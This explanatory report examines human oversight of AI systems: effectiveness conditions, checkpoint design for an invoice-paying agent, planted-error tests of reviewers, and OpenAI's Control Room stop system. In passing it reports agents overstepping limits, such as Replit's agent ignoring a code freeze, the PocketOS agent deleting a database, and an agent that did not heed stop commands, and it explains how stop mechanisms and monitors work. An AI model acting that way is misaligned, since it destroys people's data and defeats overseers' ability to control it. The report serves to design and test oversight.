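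The judgment closes a loophole. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which would know, wouldn't have to answer under Article 22. In terms of the tracing condition, the court placed the duty to answer on the party that understood the system.

The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank that refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores probably draws strongly on the score, even if an employee opens every file. If it refuses 120 after checking the applicants' income and savings, the answer is less clear. The answer also depends on how employees review the files, because they could examine all 200 carefully and still agree with most of the scores.

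### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and made two criticisms. First, people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a government can point to the human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. It can also blame the overseer if something goes wrong, as in Elish's crumple zone.

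Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm with human oversight, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it.

Green's first criticism may be too general. Approval prompts worked badly for Anthropic's testers, but heatmaps worked well for the Siemens inspectors, so people can oversee some systems if the task and display suit them. This supports Green's demand for evidence, because lawmakers can't assume that a given arrangement will work.

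Another reply is that people can oversee a system without checking each output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes additional layers of oversight, where developers look for patterns across many decisions and compliance officers enforce the rules. Baum and colleagues argue that setting an agent's rules in advance can count as oversight under Article 14. These approaches could reduce the burden on the person at the screen, but they too need evidence.

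Human involvement can also be valuable even if it doesn't reduce errors. A person who has lost a benefit or a job may want someone to listen to her and explain the decision. That is a good reason to give her a human contact with the power to reopen the case, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the contact makes the system safer.

A requirement for evidence could be hard to meet, because serious harms may be too rare for a small hospital or council to measure, and tests can be expensive. Regulators could ask for stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater, and let organisations share results if they use the same system in similar ways. If nobody can show that oversight works for a dangerous use, Green's approach implies that the agency should not rely on oversight to justify that use.

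### Autonomous weapons

The same dispute over what human control requires arises with weapons. Some critics think that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others argue that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launching a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the second view could be right in principle, but doubt that current procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could deactivate it immediately.

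On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text. The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

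## Designing and testing the human role

Laws and company policies can put a person in charge of an AI system without giving her any real chance to change what it does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if she meets four conditions.

### What a person needs to change an outcome

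| Condition | Meaning | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does, or its effects | The founder using Replit's agent could only ask it to respect the freeze |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to see the risk and what would reduce it | The approval prompt for `make clean && make` did not show which files would go |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task, choose an action and carry it out | After 50 or more prompts, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands |
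| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | A shop manager over-orders milk because her bonus depends on full shelves |

She needs all four, so improving one may achieve nothing if another is missing. A clearer prompt won't help someone who has stopped reading prompts. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. The stop commands that Meta's alignment director sent from her phone were an example.

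According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation therefore can't fairly blame an overseer if it gave them no power, information or chance to pay attention. Elish calls this situation a moral crumple zone. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This result doesn't show whether giving overseers a meaningful choice prevents crashes.

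The conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately left this open because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, so the conditions are better for working out why a checkpoint fails than for showing that it works.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework that judges oversight by whether harms become rarer or less severe, builds on these conditions. It divides knowing into three questions: whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. The `make clean` prompt fails on the first. The Siemens inspectors who saw only a score often failed on the second, because they missed a defect that was in the image. The operators at Three Mile Island failed on the third when they misread the water level. Each failure needs a different remedy, such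 as a list of affected files for the first, a heatmap for the second, and better training for the third.

The framework's criteria for acting are whether the overseer is able to intervene, which includes having the authority and being willing, and whether a workable intervention exists at that moment. The framework includes a template for documenting who oversees what, which the researchers tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found through the template that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. These trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that using it reduces harm.

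### Choosing what to review

Because a reviewer's time is limited, a team can **sort actions by their stakes and reversibility**. A person approves large or irreversible actions in advance and checks some of the small, reversible ones after they run. Classifying actions beforehand is difficult because the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, and many small actions can add up to a large one. The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect, such as Turan's simulation of a reviewer who tires.

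How well a system picks out its doubtful cases can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

A person can also **approve plans instead of single steps**. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, though nobody knows how many dangerous plans they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest another option, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes at once. The reviewer can then see whether the changes fit together, but she may skim a long batch. Batch review also works only if no change takes effect until she has finished.

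Narrow, expiring permissions protect people even when the reviewer isn't paying attention. The agent at PocketOS could not have deleted the company's data if its token had covered only web domains. Tests would still need to measure how much harm such limits prevent and how much useful work they block. If limits are too tight, users may get so many requests that they grant broad permissions to stop the requests. An expiry date ends permissions that people have forgotten, but each renewal is another request to click through.

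**Delays, staged changes and undo** give people a second chance to correct mistakes. A shop might hold a price change for an hour, apply it in one branch first, and keep the old prices to restore if needed. In the best test so far, agents using the file system by Zhong and colleagues noticed and undid the hidden damage in most tasks. But a delay helps only if someone checks the change during it, and a leak can't be undone.

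### Helping the reviewer judge

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to notice the facts that support it. A company can avoid this by having her **record her own judgment before she sees the AI's**. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, partly because it leaves a record of what she thought. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide partly counters the effect of seeing the AI's output, though people then accept the system less.

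Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's could make things worse where they already trust the AI too little. The radiologists in the knee MRI study gave their own diagnosis first and then rarely abandoned it, even when the AI was right. The practice seems best suited to tasks where people follow the AI too readily, or where a fixed rule or a second person settles disagreements. It's also impractical for many agent actions. A clerk can decide what to pay on an invoice before seeing the agent's figure, but a programmer can't work out changes to 50 files just to compare them with the agent's.

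**Outcome feedback** may help reviewers learn when the AI is wrong, although the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues found only a tentative association with synergy. Sterz and colleagues suggest training people by having them practise on examples of the system's errors.

**Deliberate friction** makes the reviewer think before she can continue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting her choose whether to see the AI's output, and asking questions such as what evidence would change her mind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects but felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A specific question such as "Which files will this delete?" is therefore probably more useful than "Are you sure?", though people may learn to click through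 that too if it appears every time.

Friction can also push people towards the wrong decision. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. A busy reviewer has a reason to approve when rejecting means filling in a form and approving takes one click. A company could instead ask for a one-line reason in both cases.

### Keeping the reviewer fit for the job

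Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. These measures don't depend on the reviewer noticing that her attention or skill has declined. However, rotation can bring in a reviewer who doesn't know what the agent has been doing. The benefits are still unproven for people who oversee agents, and regular days without AI did not prevent the fall in the Polish endoscopists' detection rate.

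A reviewer's incentives also affect the quality of oversight. A person who uses an agent for her own work is a poor independent check on it, because she wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, and dropping targets that reward speed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that more satisfying work could encourage good intentions, but notes that design can't stop someone who means to do harm.

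### An agent that pays suppliers

A hypothetical factory combines several of these measures to process the 2,000 invoices it receives each month. An agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record and prepares the payment. No payment leaves the factory's bank until 4 p.m. on the next working day.

| Action | Number per month | Size and reversibility | Who decides | Time per review |
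|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with its order and delivery | 2,000 | No money moves | Agent | None |
| Pay a matching invoice of up to €2,000 | 1,700 | Small, often recoverable | Agent, with a clerk checking a random 5% | 5 minutes |
| Pay a matching invoice of €2,000 to €25,000 | 200 | Medium, partly recoverable | Clerk | 5 minutes |
| Pay a mismatched invoice of up to €25,000 | 50 | Small or medium, possibly not owed | Clerk, after asking the buyer | 15 minutes |
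| Pay more than €25,000 | 30 | Large | Clerk and finance manager, separately | 15 minutes each |
| Pay a new supplier or a changed bank account | 20 | Possible fraud, often unrecoverable | Clerk phones the supplier, then the finance manager decides | 20 minutes and 5 minutes |
| Change the agent's own limits | 0 | Could remove every other safeguard | The agent has no permission to do this | None |

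These reviews take about 60 hours a month. Checking every small payment as well would raise the total to about 194 hours.

The €2,000 limit comes from comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of matching payments wrong, the factory permanently loses half of that money, the clerk catches 80% of the errors, and five minutes of her time cost €4. Reviewing a payment then saves an average of 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2% of its value, which exceeds the €4 cost only for payments above €2,000. If she caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the limit would be about €11,800. The factory needs to know her catch rate to set a sensible limit.

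**What the reviewer sees.** For the connectors ordered at €4.00 and billed at €4.40, the clerk sees the order, invoice and delivery record side by side, with the two prices highlighted. She also sees the buyer's reply about the phone agreement and whether the supplier's bank account has changed. The screen takes all this from the original records, because an agent's summary of its own work can hide its mistakes. For payments above €25,000, the clerk and the finance manager each enter the amount they would pay before seeing the agent's figure or each other's.

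The agent asks the clerk for approval at least three working days before an invoice is due. If nobody answers, the agent holds the payment, even though the factory may then owe a late fee. The 200 routine approvals come to about ten a day, so the clerk has time to read them.

**What the agent can do.** The agent has its own bank login, which expires every evening. The bank enforces the limits, so nothing the agent reads or concludes can change them. The limits also apply to totals. Without a person's approval, the agent can pay at most €5,000 a week to any one supplier and €60,000 a day overall. Otherwise it could split a €10,000 payment into five parts, or pay the same small invoice hundreds of times.

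**How the factory gets money back.** Until 4 p.m. on the next working day, the clerk can cancel a payment and no money moves. After that, she asks the bank to recall it, and the recipient may have to agree. If the factory has overpaid a regular supplier, it can deduct the excess from the next invoice. A fraudster may empty the account within hours, so for new or changed accounts, the phone call before payment is a better safeguard than a recall. The clerk calls a number she got independently, not the one on the invoice. The agent can't make instant payments, because they would bypass the waiting period.

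The clerk also handles 20 invoices a month without the agent, so that she can still process urgent ones if the factory has to switch the agent off.

Singapore's central bank has proposed a similar structure for financial companies, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It developed the July 2026 framework with eight companies, including HSBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Before an agent makes a payment, software checks the agent's identity and compares the payment with the rules that apply. The payment then goes through automatically, goes through with a flag for later review, or pauses. A-Team Insight reports that companies have tried the approach on routine payments within preset limits. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory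 guidance. The trials suggest that such checks are practical, but a company would still have to measure how many bad payments they stop.

### Testing the checkpoint with planted errors

The factory can measure the clerk's catch rate by adding known errors to the payments she reviews. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, which they call canaries. For the factory, a test could work as follows:

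1. The finance manager prepares 50 faulty payments, based where possible on mistakes the agent has really made.
2. She mixes them in with the clerk's normal reviews over six months. The clerk reviews about 2,300 real payments in that time, including the random checks, so only about 2% of the total are planted.
3. The bank blocks every planted payment, whatever the clerk decides.
4. The finance manager records how many planted errors the clerk stops, and how many sound payments she stops by mistake.
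5. Soon after each decision, the clerk learns whether the payment was planted and what was wrong with it.

The clerk should know that the factory runs such tests, but not when. Knowing this may make her more careful than usual. If the tests continue permanently, that extra care becomes part of how she normally works.

If she catches 40 of the 50, her catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. A larger test gives a more precise estimate.

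| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

The interval accounts only for chance variation, and it applies only to errors like the planted ones and to the reviewer who took the test. The false alarm rate also matters. If she stops 92 of the 2,300 real payments and all 92 are sound, the rate is about 4%.

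Two recent tests of AI systems that review scientific papers can guide the choice of errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used four types of error at three levels of severity, and included clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms. It spread the errors over several copies of each paper so that no copy had an unrealistic number. The factory could plant wrong prices, duplicate invoices, changed bank accounts and missing delivery records, each in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Four examples of each type at each level would make 48 errors.

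Missing records are an important part of testing the human role. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People may find omissions hard to notice too, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

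Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors may not resemble human errors, and that training on human feedback tends to leave behind the mistakes that people don't notice. If the finance manager invents all the faults herself, the clerk may do well on the test and still miss the agent's own mistakes. Using errors that earlier reviewers missed would make the test more realistic.

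### Why approval records are not enough

Approval counts can't replace this test. Suppose three reviewers each see the same 300 payments, three of which are wrong. The first approves everything, the second stops only the three wrong payments, and the third stops only three sound ones. Their approval rates are 100%, 99% and 99%, so the best and worst reviewers have the same rate. A signed log can show who approved a payment and when, which helps with accountability, but it can't show whether that person would have stopped a bad one.

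Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for other warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They also propose a new measure of whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to track but ambiguous, since a reviewer may get faster as she becomes more skilled. She can also get around a minimum review time by leaving the window open.

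Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Planted errors carry the same risk. The factory could reduce it by using the results to change the screen, the workload or the payment limits rather than to rank its clerks.

### Stopping many jobs at once

The clerk can stop one payment agent by suspending its login. An AI laboratory needs a way to stop any of the many jobs running on its computers, whose code may differ and change often. OpenAI introduced a central system for this, Control Room, in November 2026. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

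1. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an ID.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system or a researcher orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the engine refuses its further requests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The stop isn't immediate because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. It doesn't rely on the job's own code, so it works even if an agent ignores the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may keep running without new model output.

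Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take far longer than the stop itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, teams were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If each step took its full time, the model could continue for an hour before the 35-second stop began. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. A stop function therefore can't replace limits on what an agent can reach, and OpenAI also isolates its research models from the live internet.

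Under the August rule, the activity stops unless someone can show that the alert is false, which is a sensible default. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a similar default for technical failures, in which model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. The drawback is that false alarms and faults interrupt legitimate work. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

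Stopping by default suits research and supplier payments, where a delay mostly means lost time and money. It would be dangerous for an automated insulin pump, which needs a safe way to continue when its software fails.

### When to remove a checkpoint

Some checkpoints add delay without making decisions more accurate, as at Siemens when the inspectors saw only a score. An organisation may be better off removing such checkpoints. Review can also be the main expense. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, while model usage made up 20–25%. Pan argues that a bank should be able to say which risk each checkpoint controls.

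The payment example shows how to make the decision. The clerk approves 200 matching invoices of €2,000 to €25,000 each month. If they average €6,000 and the error rate is 0.5%, one payment a month is wrong, and the factory permanently loses half of it, or €3,000. The clerk's reviews cost €800. She also stops about 8 sound payments by mistake, and sorting those out costs €20 each, or €160.

| Clerk's catch rate | Loss prevented per month | Cost of review and false alarms | Net benefit |
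|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €2,400 | €960 | €1,440 |
| 32% | €960 | €960 | €0 |
| 13.6% | €408 | €960 | −€552 |

The checkpoint saves more than it costs if the clerk catches more than 32% of the errors. A test with 50 planted errors is large enough to show whether the clerk does, because the whole interval for the catch rate, from 67% to 89%, is above 32%. Comparing real losses with and without the clerk would take years, since only about one payment a month is wrong.

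If her catch rate were below 32%, the factory should first find out why. She might not be able to see the delivery record, or she might have too many payments to review. If fixing such problems didn't help, there could still be reasons to keep her approval:

- **The law or an auditor requires it.** Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.
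- **It prevents deliberate fraud.** If two people must approve a payment, neither can secretly pay herself. A test of the agent's mistakes doesn't measure this benefit.
- **It guards against rare disasters.** One €500,000 mistake could outweigh years of review costs, but this is a good reason only if the reviewer would be likely to recognise it.
- **It gives people someone to turn to.** A supplier whose invoice the agent has rejected may need a person with the power to reopen the case.

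Many of these purposes don't require a person to approve every payment. A supplier can have a contact who gets involved only after a complaint, and an auditor may accept checks on a sample. If the factory keeps an approval step only to comply with the law, it shouldn't count that step as protection against the agent's errors.

Removing the clerk's approval also removes a source of information about the agent. The factory could keep the waiting period and have her check a random 50 of the 200 payments each month. At an error rate of 0.5%, her sample would usually contain no errors. If the rate rose to 5%, it would contain two or three errors a month on average, and the factory could bring the checkpoint back if she found them.
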